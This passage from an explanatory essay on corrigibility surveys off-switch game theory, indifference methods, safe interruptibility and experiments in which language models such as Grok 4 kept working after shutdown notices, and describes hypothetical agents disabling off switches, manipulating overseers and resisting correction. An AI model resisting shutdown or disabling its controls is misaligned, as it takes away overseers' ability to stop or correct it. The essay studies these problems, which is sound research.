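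We can apply the test for intention to this robot with waiting as the reference policy. If the person were certain to allow the action whenever it was good, waiting would be worth 0.42, which is more than 0.2. Guaranteeing that the action also went ahead when it was bad would make waiting worse. The robot therefore intends to go ahead when the person would wrongly stop it, and going ahead when the person would rightly stop it is an unwanted side effect.

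More generally, let *g* be the robot's probability that the action is good. Acting is worth 2*g* − 1 and waiting is worth *g* + *r* − 1. If *g* is at least 0.5, the robot waits only when *r* is greater than *g*, so it defers only to a person whose judgement it trusts more than its own. The table shows its choice when it believes the person is right 95 per cent of the time.

| Robot's probability that the action is good | Acting at once | Waiting | Choice |
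|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.55 | Waits |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.85 | Waits |
| 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.94 | Acts at once |

Being overconfident about the action therefore has the same effect as underestimating the person. If the evidence justified a probability of only 0.6, the robot in the last row gets 0.2 on average instead of the 0.98 it expected.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the person always chooses correctly, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad (Theorem 1). The person's decision gives the robot information, and more information cannot lower the expected value of a good decision-maker's choice. A robot that is certain of the action's value learns nothing from that decision, so it is willing to wait only for someone who never makes a mistake (Corollary 1).

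All this depends on the robot's model having an arrow from the action's value to the person's decision. If the robot believes the switch is pressed at random, it will estimate that waiting is no better than the better of acting and switching itself off. In the example, waiting is worth only 0.1 if the switch is pressed at random half the time. A robot with this structural error will bypass even a person with perfect judgement.

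Real people make mistakes, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model a person who makes more of them when less is at stake. This person allows an action worth *U* with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−*U*/β)),

where a larger β means more mistakes. For an action worth +1 or −1, being right 55 per cent of the time corresponds to a β of about 5. If the action were worth +10 or −10, the same person would be right 88 per cent of the time. Waiting would then be worth 4.8 and acting at once 2, so the robot would wait. A robot with a poor opinion of someone's judgement may therefore still defer to them on important matters. The reverse case is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. The car knows what it is supposed to do, and the toddler has little idea of when to stop it, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think it would be irresponsible to give the toddler an off-switch.

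When the robot's belief about *U* is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the benefit of waiting over the best alternative is

σ²E[π′] − |μ| Pr(*C*).

Here π′ is how fast the person's chance of allowing the action rises with its value, and *C* is the event that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The robot gains more from waiting if it is more uncertain and if the person's decisions follow the action's value more closely. The subtracted term is what the robot would expect to lose if someone overruled it just as often but at random.

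According to *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), a robot that is too uncertain has a strong reason to wait but is too inefficient to be useful. Some uncertainty is still necessary in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), where the robot estimates what a person values from a preference the person communicates. If the person's rationality is limited, the robot leaves its off switch enabled only if it remains uncertain about what the person values.

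In the original game, the person's decision is also the robot's only source of information about the action. The robot has a reason to keep its switch only while that decision adds to what it knows. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that a robot with another source might disable its switch, learn what it can, and then decide for itself. In the example, an investigation that gave the right answer 99 per cent of the time would be worth 0.59 to the robot, more than the 0.55 it expects from a person who is right 95 per cent of the time.

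### How a request to shut down changes an agent's beliefs

Thorstad objects that Thornley's theorem describes an agent that nobody has asked to shut down. If someone does ask, the agent revises its beliefs before it acts. It now thinks the shutdown button is more likely to be pressed, and it has a reason to suspect that continuing would have bad results.

Suppose the coffee robot also assigns a value of −50 to a kitchen fire, and it thinks there is one chance in a thousand that making coffee will start one. Carrying on is then worth about 0.95, and shutting down is worth 0. The person now asks it to stop. If the robot believes that people are 100 times as likely to ask when there is a real danger of fire, its estimate of that danger rises to about 9 per cent. Carrying on is now worth about −3.6, so the robot shuts down. But if it believes that people ask just as often when there is no such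 danger, its estimate stays at one in a thousand and it carries on.

Thorstad criticises the claim that an AI system on the verge of causing a catastrophe would be hard to shut down. He argues that anyone who makes this claim must assume that agents will be badly confused about human preferences, or largely unconcerned with them, even when people state them emphatically. He is right that this assumption needs its own defence, but the confusion can be quite narrow. The robot that carries on cares about fires and knows how common they are, and is wrong only about why people ask it to stop.

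### A sign error that makes orders irrelevant

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how a mistake about what people value can remove a program's reason to obey. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the approach behind the off-switch game, a program tries to maximise a person's reward while learning what that reward is.

Carey's program knows the person's reward function except for one number, θ, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability. One action is worth 2 − 52θ, which is either 2 or −50, and a safe alternative is worth 1. There is a 0.1 probability that a programmer mistakenly wrote a plus sign instead of the minus, in which case the program believes the action is worth 2 + 52θ. The program does not know that this error is possible.

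The faulty program expects either 2 or 54 from the action. Both are more than 1, so nothing it could learn about θ would change its choice. It believes that the person chooses the best option more than 99 per cent of the time, so an order to shut down should be very surprising. But it can respond only by moving probability between θ = 0 and θ = 1, and it expects to gain by carrying on in both cases, so it ignores the order.

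In 5 per cent of games the program is faulty and the action is harmful. These games lower the average result by 2.5. Each of the other games yields at most 2, so no strategy gives the person a positive average.

The person does better if the programmers hard-code the program to obey shutdown orders. By ordering the safe alternative first and then shutdown, the person gets 1 from a sound program and 0 from a faulty one, for an average of 0.9. But the hard-coded rule doesn't correct the faulty program's false belief. If that program can avoid the state in which the person is able to order shutdown, it adopts avoiding that state as a new subgoal, because it would have to obey the order and expects the person to sometimes give it by mistake.

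A wrong prior causes the same problem as a wrong sign. For example, a program that is certain θ is 0 expects 2 from the harmful action and has no reason to stop. Carey argues that to be safe in this way, a program would have to be uncertain about everything that could matter, which would take far too much computation. Designers will have to use approximations, which may contain errors, and people want a shutdown button precisely for cases where something else has failed.

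### What each side knows

A robot can also bypass a person without any mistake on either side. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, keep the shared goal and the perfectly rational person, but they give the person and the AI assistant different information. In their main example, a person wants to delete some files. Only she knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the assistant knows whether the code for the job is legacy or modern. The four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

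| Operating system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always asks before running the code, the person does best to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, for an average payoff of 1. If the assistant instead runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, the average payoff rises to 1.75, the highest possible. Even a well-informed observer who wanted the highest payoff would therefore have the assistant run code without asking half the time.

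Garber and colleagues prove that if one side knows everything relevant that the other knows, that side can make every decision. If the person could see the code too, the assistant could always defer, and they would get an average payoff of 2.

This analysis assumes that both sides know the structure of the game, including who can see what. If the assistant is wrong about this, it may defer too much or too little. Suppose it wrongly believes that the person can see the code. It always asks her and expects a payoff of 2, but they get only 1 because she can't tell legacy code from modern. Now suppose that she can see the code but the assistant believes she can't. It runs legacy code without asking, only because it underestimates what she knows, and they get 1.75 instead of 2.

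Giving people more information therefore won't make an assistant defer more unless the assistant knows they have it. Even then, it can have the opposite effect. Garber and colleagues describe a variant with two kinds of code and three versions of the operating system, 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0. The best plan is for the assistant to ask about both kinds of code when the person can see only the first digit of the version number, but to run one kind without asking when she can see the whole number. The assistant then defers less, and the average payoff rises from 1 to about 1.33. The extra information lets them run the code in every case except the worst one, but only if the assistant asks about just one kind.

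### Agents that misjudge their own end

An agent learns about most dangers by experience, but it can't learn from its own permanent shutdown. Researchers have studied this problem with AIXI, a theoretical agent devised by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. AIXI, which no real computer could run, considers every environment that a computer could in principle simulate, gives more weight to simpler ones, and takes the actions with the highest expected reward.

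Under some of AIXI's hypotheses, the probabilities of its possible next observations add up to less than one. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) interprets the missing probability as the chance that the agent dies, meaning that it makes no more observations and takes no more actions. The paper proves that the agent then values death exactly as it would a state that brings zero reward forever (Theorem 5).

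Death is worth 0 to the agent even if nobody programs that value in. Suppose a robot gets a reward of 1 for each hour with coffee and 0.1 for each hour without. Death is then the worst possible outcome, so the robot avoids it. If 2 is subtracted from every hourly reward, the robot still prefers hours with coffee by the same amount, but every hour's reward is now negative and death, still worth 0, is the best outcome. In more common models, adding a constant to all the rewards would not change what the agent does. Martin and colleagues prove that an agent of this kind that knows its true environment will avoid certain death if its rewards are never negative and seek it if they are always negative.

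AIXI does not know its true environment, so it has to estimate the risk of death from experience. Martin and colleagues compare the true, risky environment with a safe one that is otherwise the same. Whenever AIXI survives a risk, Bayes' rule shifts its belief towards the safe environment, and only its death could shift its belief the other way. In the long run, its estimate of the risk on the path it is following falls to zero, however high the true risk is (Theorems 10 and 11).

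An agent that survives by luck can come to underestimate its risk of shutdown and lose the subgoal of preventing it. Suppose a robot delivers one coffee an hour, plans 13 hours ahead and faces a 5 per cent risk of permanent shutdown each hour. At first it thinks the risk is equally likely to be 5 per cent or zero. Disabling its off switch would mean delivering one fewer coffee, but would save 3.75 coffees on average if the risk is real. The robot therefore expects to save about 1.9 coffees and disables the switch. If it instead can't reach the switch for the first 20 hours and happens to survive them, it gives the 5 per cent risk a probability of only 0.26. It then expects disabling the switch to save 0.99 coffees, less than the one it would give up, so it leaves the switch alone, even though disabling it would still save 3.75 on average.

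The effect is limited to risks the agent takes. An agent that never jumps off a cliff gets no evidence that jumping is safe, so it can go on believing that a jump would be fatal. Martin and colleagues point out that AIXI may therefore become sure that it will not die while still believing that it could.

Robots that people switch off and on again face a similar problem. Such a robot can remember only shutdowns that ended, because a permanent one would leave no memory. After fifty shutdowns, its memories would seem to be good evidence that being switched off is always temporary. The robot could come to expect a restart through ordinary learning, and this belief would remove its reason to stay on.

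The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks that AIXI has a deeper misconception. *Anvil Problem* quotes him as saying that AIXI will at some point drop an anvil on its own head "just to see what happens". His reason is that AIXI can't represent an outside event changing its own computation. AIXI calculates what it will do in each possible future by applying the same rule for choosing actions. That rule is not part of any environment it considers, so the anvil can't change the rule in any future it predicts.

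This is compatible with what Martin and colleagues found. AIXI can consider that its observations might end when the anvil falls, but it has no direct way to consider that the anvil might damage its ability to choose while leaving its camera working. A coffee robot with the same design could foresee that a press of its off switch would end its observations, but it would overlook the danger from someone who slowed its processor. Yudkowsky's argument is a good reason not to rely on AIXI to protect itself. It does not prove that AIXI would destroy itself, since AIXI might still learn to predict that anvils end rewards.

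*The Problem with AIXI* discusses a remedy that Hutter suggested. A person watches AIXI, lowers its reward when it starts to lift an anvil, and raises its reward when it moves away from other dangers. This training has to happen before an accident. An agent trained this way would avoid anvils to keep its reward, without believing that they could damage it. Its subgoal would be useful but based on a false model, and the agent might not avoid dangers that its trainer never thought of.

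In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau instead change the model by making the code of agents patterned on AIXI part of the environment, so that events there can alter the code.

### What language models do when a shutdown is coming

Experimenters can tell a language model that a shutdown is coming and what it will interrupt. Palisade Research, which studies the capabilities and motivations of AI systems, has run the best-known tests of this kind. In the version that Thorstad describes, Schlatter and colleagues (2026) gave thirteen models a series of maths problems. Partway through, they told each model that its next request for a problem would run a script to shut it down. They counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems.

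The three most capable models, o3 and GPT-5 from OpenAI and Grok 4 from xAI, resisted shutdown in 88 to 95 per cent of runs. They had no reason to think that it would do more than interrupt the maths. Schlatter and colleagues then added instructions to allow the shutdown. One instruction reduced resistance to 2 per cent in o3 and to zero in GPT-5, but Grok 4 was much harder to stop.

| What the instructions told Grok 4 about shutdown | Runs in which it resisted |
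|---|---|
| Nothing about complying | Between 88% and 95% |
| To comply | 72% |
| To comply even if this interfered with its task | 67% |
| That shutdown took priority over every other instruction | 2% |

Thorstad accepts that some models resist shutdown in some situations, but he doubts that this is strong evidence about catastrophes. The test used a single task with nothing harmful at stake, and most of the resistance that remained after clear instructions came from one of the thirteen models.

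Rajamanoharan and Nanda, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, replied that the instructions were ambiguous because the user had asked the model both to answer the maths problems and to allow a shutdown, without making it clear which mattered more. They built a similar test and ran Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times in each condition. They counted a run as compliant only if the model immediately took the step that led to its shutdown, so their rates are not directly comparable with Palisade's.

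| What Gemini 2.5 Pro knew | Runs in which it complied at once |
|---|---|
| A shutdown was coming | 7% |
| It should allow the shutdown | 84% |
| Shutdown came before all other instructions, and how to carry it out | 100% |
| The same, and that a newer model would replace it after it was wiped | 100% |

OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time under the last two sets of instructions. Some of the earlier failures came from mistaken beliefs. Gemini sometimes thought it could comply by doing nothing, when it had to request the next problem. It also sometimes wondered whether the shutdown notice was part of the puzzle. This happened in a third of the non-compliant runs without an instruction to allow shutdown, and in 89 per cent of the non-compliant runs with that instruction, which were fewer.

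Rajamanoharan and Nanda also moved the shutdown request to after the model had submitted its answers. All three models then complied every time. This is close to the test for intention, because the answers were now safe whether or not the model allowed the shutdown. The result suggests that the models had resisted earlier in order to finish the maths.

Palisade largely agrees about why the models resisted. In an interview on The Cognitive Revolution, *All Compute Is Food*, Palisade's director Jeffrey Ladish attributes the resistance to a strong drive to complete tasks rather than a survival drive as such. He and his colleagues see this as a problem in its own right. Palisade Research's *Help keep AI under human control* argues that current training seems to produce models that "go hard" at tasks, which makes them harder to interrupt. The two groups disagree about how much the wording of the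 instructions explains and how worrying the behaviour is.

Ambiguity explains the results for o3 and GPT-5 quite well, since a plain request to comply almost ended their resistance. It explains Grok 4's results less well. Telling Grok 4 to comply even at the expense of its task removed the main ambiguity, but resistance only fell from 72 to 67 per cent. Grok 4 may have understood what the user wanted and still given more weight to the maths.

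A drive to finish tasks is still enough to give an agent the instrumental goal of staying switched on, as it was for Omohundro's chess robot. But in the models Rajamanoharan and Nanda tested, a sentence or two from the user was enough to outweigh that goal.

Their results provide less evidence about whether a model's response depends on what shutdown would end. They mentioned wiping and replacement only alongside instructions that already produced full compliance. This rules out a survival drive strong enough to override those instructions in that setting, but a weaker one would not have shown up. A more sensitive experiment would use instructions that a model follows only some of the time, such as those that left Grok 4 at 67 per cent. Researchers would tell the model in some runs that it would resume the maths later, in others that another system would finish it, and in others that nobody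 would. If the model resisted less whenever the maths would get done anyway, this would be good evidence that it resisted shutdown only to get the maths done.

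## Agents built to plan with a deliberately false model

If an agent protects its off-switch only because it expects someone to press it, a designer could remove that subgoal by making the agent plan as if nobody ever will. The designer would not have to change the agent's final goal, or even understand it. Researchers have proposed several ways of making agents plan like this since 2010. The main difficulty is that an agent that ignores a real possibility when planning also stops preparing for it.

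Suppose the coffee robot spills hot water whenever someone stops it, and the spill lowers its utility by 0.5. It can prevent the spill by fitting a lid before it starts, which lowers its utility by 0.02. The true probability that someone will stop it is 0.3, but the robot plans as if the probability were 0.

| Plan | Value in the robot's planning model | True expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Go straight without the lid | 1 | 0.55 |
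| Fit the lid, then go straight | 0.98 | 0.68 |
| Disable the switch | 0.9 | 0.9 |

As the designer intended, the robot no longer disables its switch. But it also refuses the lid, so it gets 0.55 on average, when accepting the lid would have given it 0.68 and left the switch working.

A less extreme falsehood would do better here. If the robot planned with any probability between 0.04 and 0.08, it would fit the lid and leave the switch alone. The designer would need to know all the costs to find that range, and it does not always exist. For example, if the lid cost 0.05, the robot would consider it worth fitting only at a probability above 0.1, and at those probabilities it would rate disabling the switch even higher.

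### Compensating the agent for a shutdown

In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagined a person guarding an AI system with a finger on the detonator for some explosives. The system has a reason to seize the detonator before misbehaving. If it did not care whether the explosives went off, seizing the detonator would only complicate its plan, so it would probably leave the detonator alone, and the person could still use it.

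To produce this indifference, Armstrong changes the agent's utility function and leaves its beliefs as they are. Let *X* be the event in question, here a press of the switch. For each history up to that point, let *U*₁ be the agent's expected utility if *X* happens and *U*₀ its expected utility if *X* does not. In every outcome where *X* happens, the agent's utility *u* becomes

*v* = *u* − *U*₁ + *U*₀.

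The agent then expects the same utility whether or not *X* happens, and Armstrong proves that its earlier decisions do not depend on how likely *X* is. If the coffee robot goes straight without the lid and someone presses the switch, its utility is −0.5, which the compensating term raises to 1. With the lid, the term raises −0.02 to 0.98. These are the values in the middle column of the table, so the robot makes the same choices as one that believes nobody will press the switch, and it refuses the lid because the compensation also covers the spill.

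Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, call this kind of result effective disbelief. They prove that an agent acts as if an event were impossible if it gets a fixed reward *c* when the event happens and its normal reward otherwise. The coffee robot would then value going straight 0.1(1 − *q*) more than disabling the switch, for any press probability *q* below 1. An observer who saw only the robot's choices could not tell a false belief from an accurate belief combined with the fixed reward.

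This simpler method works only for events the agent cannot make more or less likely. If the robot could talk the person out of pressing the switch, the size of *c* would matter. In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues prove that an agent has a reason to prevent shutdown if the reward for it is too low, and a reason to cause shutdown if the reward is too high. An agent that could not reach its own button might do harm so that people would press it. The compensating term avoids both problems by adjusting to what the agent expects from carrying on.

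Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that the designer has to calculate the term from the agent's own model. Suppose the coffee machine always works, but the robot believes it works only 80 per cent of the time. A designer who used the true figure would make a shutdown worth 1 to the robot, which expects only 0.8 from carrying on. The robot would then sacrifice up to 0.2 to get someone to stop it.

Armstrong and O'Rourke also show how a false belief can make an agent behave honestly. In their example, a robot at a concert gives wristbands to people who look old enough to drink, and later earns a reward for each drink it serves to someone with a wristband. Human staff check only 1 per cent of guests, so the robot gives wristbands to everyone. This earns it 0.99 per guest on average, against about 0.50 for giving them only to guests who look old enough. If its rewards count only when a human checks,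 it acts as if every guest will be checked and gives wristbands only to people it believes are adults.

### Keeping interruptions out of what an agent learns

A learning agent can learn to avoid being stopped even if it has no explicit belief about its off-switch. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a warehouse robot that can either sort boxes indoors or carry boxes in from outside, which is more valuable. It rains half the time, and if the robot is outside when it rains, a person shuts it down and carries it inside. The robot learns that going outside brings less reward, so it stays indoors.

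Their solution is to treat the interruption as a temporary change in the agent's own behaviour. While someone interrupts it, the agent follows a different policy, such as standing still. What it learns from this depends on the learning method. Q-learning, a standard method, keeps an estimate *Q* of the value of each action *a* in each state *s*. After each step it moves the estimate towards

*r* + γ max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′),

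where *r* is the reward, γ the discount factor, *s*′ the next state, and the maximum is over the actions *a*′ available there. The formula uses the best next action even if an interruption forced the agent to take another, so the estimates approach what the agent could earn if nobody interrupted it again. Another method, Sarsa, uses the action the agent actually took next, so its estimates include the interruptions. Orseau and Armstrong correct this by having Sarsa use an action drawn from the agent's normal policy instead.

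In one example with a discount factor of 0.5, an agent chooses between two actions. The first earns a reward of 1 at every step, worth 2 in total, but takes the agent to a place where people may interrupt it. The second earns 0.9 at every step, worth 1.8 in total, and keeps the agent away from that place. If people interrupt at least half the time, the first action is worth at most 1.75. An agent that accounts for interruptions therefore takes the second action and avoids them, while a safely interruptible agent keeps taking the first.

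The proofs for these two methods require the agent to keep trying every action in every state. Interruptions must therefore leave it some chance to explore, though that chance can shrink towards zero. Orseau and Armstrong also prove a weaker result for an ideal agent that learns to do well in any deterministic environment a computer could simulate. They do not know whether every learning method allows such a correction.

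If the cost of a spill came with the forced action of stopping, a Q-learning coffee robot's estimates for its other actions would leave that cost out, so it would have no reason to fit the lid. Orseau and Armstrong acknowledge a similar problem with scheduled interruptions, which they think may need a completely different solution. If people stop a robot at two o'clock every night, it should arrange its work so that stopping does little damage.

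### Ignoring a change of goal

The same idea applies when people want to change an agent's goal. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) considers agents that judge future events by their current reward function. An agent that foresees changes to this function resists them, like the realistic agent described earlier. In an example with rocks and diamonds, it avoids the user and keeps gathering rocks. The alternative is an agent that ignores such changes when planning.

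Such an agent resembles the "ignorant" agent that accepted the tea program earlier, except that its designers made it ignorant on purpose. It has no reason to avoid the user, but it does not prepare for the change either. If the coffee robot is in a shop an hour before its owner switches it to making tea, it will not spend even 0.01 on tea bags.

### Planning in an edited world

The designs described so far alter the agent's rewards or its learning. In *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, Holtman (2021) instead alters the model the agent plans with. A machine learning system constructs a world model that is deliberately different from the real world. The agent works out which action would be best in that imaginary world, then takes that action in the real one.

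The coffee robot's designer would keep an accurate causal model for learning and, before each plan, make a copy in which the variable for the switch press is always "no press". The robot could then record that people press the switch on 30 per cent of errands without using that figure to choose its actions.

Holtman uses counterfactual planning to design an emergency stop button, and an interlock that would stop an agent before it could rapidly increase its own intelligence. Another design gives people a terminal for improving the agent's reward function while suppressing its incentive to manipulate them. The approach is broader than the compensating term because a designer can edit any part of the planning world. But any edit that removes the agent's reason to resist an event also removes its reason to prepare for it, unless the designer restores the reason to prepare.

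### No reason to keep the switch working

Soares and colleagues studied an agent that acts, observes whether someone has pressed its shutdown button, and then acts again. With a compensating term added to its utility function, the agent shuts down when someone presses the button. Until then, it chooses exactly as if it believed that nobody would, so it neglects precautions that matter only if someone does.

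They prove that this agent will not give up anything, however small, to keep its shutdown working. Their example is an agent that writes software for heavy machinery on a building site. If making the machines stop when someone presses the button takes slightly more effort, the agent leaves that feature out, even if its utility function heavily penalises machines that keep running. The compensation cancels the penalty, so only the saved effort affects the agent's choice. Likewise, the coffee robot would not give up 0.001 to tighten a loose wire in its switch, and would build a helper without a switch if that saved 0.001.

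Their other objection concerns how the agent reasons about the button. Suppose the agent gets 10 if a fair coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If it only watches, it expects 5. But it could build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only if the coin lands heads. The agent values each plan by what it expects if nobody presses the button, so it values this one at 10 and builds the arm. Soares and colleagues call this managing the news, because the arm doesn't make heads more likely.

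They think counterfactual reasoning might solve this problem. Suppose the agent asks what would happen if something held the button in place, however the coin landed. The agent would then learn nothing about the coin from the arm, and both plans would be worth 5. A causal model with the button fixed at "not pressed" gives this answer, which is a reason to prefer an edited model to a compensating term.

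Soares and colleagues consider the agent's neglect of the switch harder to fix, because it follows from how the compensation balances the two cases. They say that Armstrong's own version avoids this failure but still makes agents act on false beliefs and take bad gambles. Adding a rule to preserve shutdown above all else would not work either, since the agent might then use its resources to check its switch over and over.

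People can partly address this problem by looking after the switch themselves and ordering the robot to fit a lid. This seems reasonable for a kitchen robot with a few known hazards, but less reassuring for an agent that writes its own software or builds other machines, because people would have to anticipate every precaution that the agent has no reason to take. Armstrong and O'Rourke present indifference as a tool for particular moments, and hope that later research will produce agents that actively help people correct them.

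### When the agent can learn the truth

A false belief may not last if the agent updates it on evidence. Suppose the designer gives the coffee robot a prior of 99 per cent that the risk of a press is 0.01, and 1 per cent that it is 0.3. Its average estimate of the risk starts at about 0.013. If someone presses the switch on the first errand, the estimate rises to about 0.08, and a press on the second raises it to about 0.27. Even with no spill to avoid, the robot now disables its switch, since 0.27 is above the threshold of 0.1. Setting the initial probability of a press to exactly 0 does not solve the problem, because Bayes' rule would then require dividing by zero after the first press, and the designer would have to decide what the robot does next.

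Armstrong's agent doesn't need a false model. It can know exactly how likely a button press is and stay indifferent to it, as long as its compensation is updated when its expectations change. Soares and colleagues give the example of an agent that starts out indifferent to shutdown and then wins the lottery. If its compensation stayed fixed, it would now have more to lose from a shutdown and a reason to prevent one. Armstrong also found that the formula fails if the agent learns that *X* is certain to happen, because it then needs the expected utility of outcomes that are now impossible, which again means dividing by zero. He therefore recommends tying *X* to something like a quantum measurement, so that the agent cannot work out in advance that *X* is certain or impossible.

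New evidence also doesn't undo the edit to a planning model, because the designer makes the same edit each time the agent plans. This protection fails if anything the agent has learned about presses influences its choices in another way. Suppose the robot also records how well each plan turns out. With spills, going straight averages 0.55 and disabling the switch averages 0.9. If the planner ranks plans by these averages, the robot will disable its switch even though its planning model contains no presses.

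An agent that knows how it works might also change its own design. Armstrong and O'Rourke note that an agent would neither gain nor lose by deleting its compensation, so a trivial advantage might be enough to make it do so. They suggest cancelling slightly less than all of the later reward to make the arrangement more stable. In contrast, a robot that plans in an edited world and can foresee what a new program would do has a reason to keep its design. If someone offers it a program that plans with the true risk, it predicts that the program will give up 0.1 to disable a switch that nobody will press, so it would give up as much as 0.1 to keep its false model. This discourages the robot from changing its own design, but it also gives the robot a reason to resist a designer who wants to correct the model.

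For language models, developers can try to train in a false belief directly, and only experiments can show how well it holds up.

### Changing preferences and leaving beliefs alone

Another approach is to keep the agent's beliefs accurate and change its preferences. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes training agents to have Preferences Only between Same-length Trajectories (POST), where a trajectory is a whole course of events up to shutdown. The agent can prefer one ten-minute trajectory to another, but it has no preference between a ten-minute trajectory and a five-minute one. Thornley proves that POST, together with some other conditions, leads to Neutrality+, which means that the agent maximises expected utility but ignores how likely each trajectory length is.

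Suppose the coffee robot's errand is short if someone stops it and long if it finishes, and the robot gives the two lengths equal weight. Disabling the switch makes the long errand more likely, but the robot ignores this. Disabling it also lowers the long errand's value by 0.1, so the robot leaves the switch alone. Fitting the lid lowers the value of either errand by 0.02 but saves 0.5 in the short one, for an average gain of 0.23, so the robot fits it. This robot still plans for the short errand, whereas a robot that believes nobody will press the switch does not.

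Ignoring the probabilities can still lead to mistakes. With equal weights, the robot would give up as much as 0.25 for a lid that is worth only 0.15 at the true risk of 0.3. The approach also shares one of the weaknesses that Soares and colleagues found. The robot will not give up anything to repair a faulty switch, because the repair only makes a shorter errand more likely. It also will not give up anything to hide a helper that lacks a switch, so people may notice such a helper more easily.

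Thorstad describes a test of the proposal by Cullen and colleagues (2026), who trained agents to collect coins in small grid worlds where pressing a button extends the game. They used two scores. If Pr(*l*) is the probability that the agent's policy leads to a game of length *l*, then

Neutrality = −Σ Pr(*l*) log₂ Pr(*l*),

which is highest when every available length is equally likely. Usefulness measures how many coins the agent collects compared with the most it could expect in a game of the same length, averaged over lengths. The trained agents came close to the best possible result on both scores.

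Thorstad objects that an agent can score high on Usefulness and still perform far worse than it could. Suppose the short game offers one coin and the long game a hundred. An agent that chooses between the two lengths at random averages 50.5 coins, while one that always extends the game gets 100. Both have perfect Usefulness, because each collects everything available in the time it has. He calls the lost performance a "safety tax" and argues that people should establish how serious shutdown resistance is before accepting that loss. Cullen and colleagues recognise that their score differs from usefulness in the ordinary sense.

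A preference that ignores how long the agent runs makes the agent less useful because it removes every reason to last longer, including harmless ones. If a flat battery also ends the errand, a coffee robot with this preference will not give anything up to recharge. A robot with a false belief about its off-switch will still do so, because its model of the battery is accurate. The false belief affects less of the robot's ordinary work, but it leaves the robot unprepared for the shutdowns that people carry out.

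## Inferring an agent's model from its behaviour

A robot that leaves its off-switch alone may believe that nobody will press it, or it may know the true risk and have a reward that makes up for being stopped. Its designer can look up which is true, but anyone else has to infer it from how the robot behaves and how that behaviour changes with its situation.

### Guaranteeing an outcome

Definition 6 tests for intention in the agent's own model, which an observer usually cannot see. Ward and colleagues therefore give a second definition that uses only behaviour. They treat the agent as a policy oracle, a function Γ that takes an environment, including any changes someone has made to it, and gives the policy the agent follows there. Let *M* be the usual environment and π the agent's policy in it. Now fix some variables **Y**, in some settings **W**, at the values they would have under π, and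 call the result *M*(**Y**, **W**). Under Definition 13, the agent behaviourally intends the outcomes fixed in this way if

Γ(*M*) ≠ Γ(*M*(**Y**, **W**))

and no smaller choice of variables or settings changes the policy. The definition contains no utility function, so the observer does not need to know what the agent wants.

Suppose there is a 0.3 chance that someone will press the coffee robot's off switch, and the robot disables the switch. Someone then disconnects the switch and shows the robot that the switch no longer works. The robot now goes straight to the espresso machine. Its policy changed once it was sure to stay on, so it had been disabling the switch to stay on.

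By Theorem 14, behavioural intention agrees with Definition 6 under two conditions. The agent must be robustly optimal, meaning that after every possible change to the environment, it follows a policy that maximises expected utility in the new environment. It must also choose π over an alternative only if π is strictly better.

The proof compares π with the policy π′ that the agent adopts after the guarantee. Guaranteeing the results of π does not change the value of π, because π would have produced them anyway. If the agent had not intended those results, π would still be better than π′, and an optimal agent would not have changed. If the agent did intend them, the guarantee makes π′ at least as good as π. An optimal agent changes if π′ is better, and the second condition makes it change if the two are equally good.

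An agent with a false belief can easily fail the first condition. Suppose someone secretly disconnects the switch. An optimal agent would go straight to the machine, but the robot still believes the switch works, so it disables the switch as before. An observer who assumed that the robot was optimal would wrongly conclude that it had not been trying to stay on. To test a mistaken agent, an experimenter has to change both the environment and the agent's belief about it, then check that the belief has changed.

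### Demonstrations with CoinRun and GPT-4

Ward and colleagues first applied the test to existing results from CoinRun, the video game in which an agent was trained with the coin always at the end of the level. When experimenters put the coin directly in front of this agent, it still went on to the end of the level, so getting the coin did not by itself explain why it went there. Agents trained with coins in many places did change course, so they passed the test for intending to get the coin. The definition also requires checking every smallest set of outcomes, which was not feasible.

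The first agent's behaviour does not show whether its goal or its model was wrong. An agent that wanted coins but did not recognise one in the middle of a level would also have walked past it.

The other demonstrations used GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023.

| Situation | What the experimenters added | What GPT-4 did |
|---|---|---|
| A user fears a heart attack and asks about chewing aspirin | An ambulance is already on its way | Recommended aspirin, having first told the user to call for help |
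| GPT-4 has to make the user say "banana" | The user says "banana" | Stopped hinting |
| The same | The user says "apple" | Went on hinting at a banana |
| The same, but the user will say "banana" only after "monkey" | The user says "monkey" | Moved on from "monkey" to "banana" |

The last row shows an instrumental goal. GPT-4 tried to get the user to say "monkey" only until the user had said it. These examples are illustrative and do not measure how often the model behaves this way. Ward and colleagues counted any change in the meaning of a reply as a change of policy, and they acknowledge that replies can depend subtly on the wording of a prompt.

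One of their cases shows how this can mislead. A user asked GPT-4 for an English translation of a French text that contained instructions for making an explosive, and it complied. When the user added that they already knew how to make this explosive, GPT-4 refused. Applied mechanically, Definition 13 implies that GPT-4 had translated the text in order to teach the user to make explosives.

Ward and colleagues offer two interpretations. GPT-4 may not have recognised what the text was about until the user named the explosive. In that case it did not intend to teach anyone about explosives, and it was in the same position as Louis, who did not know the pedestrian was his uncle. Or it may have recognised the text from the start, and the added sentence made it give more weight to avoiding harm and less to being helpful. In that case the teaching may have been intentional.

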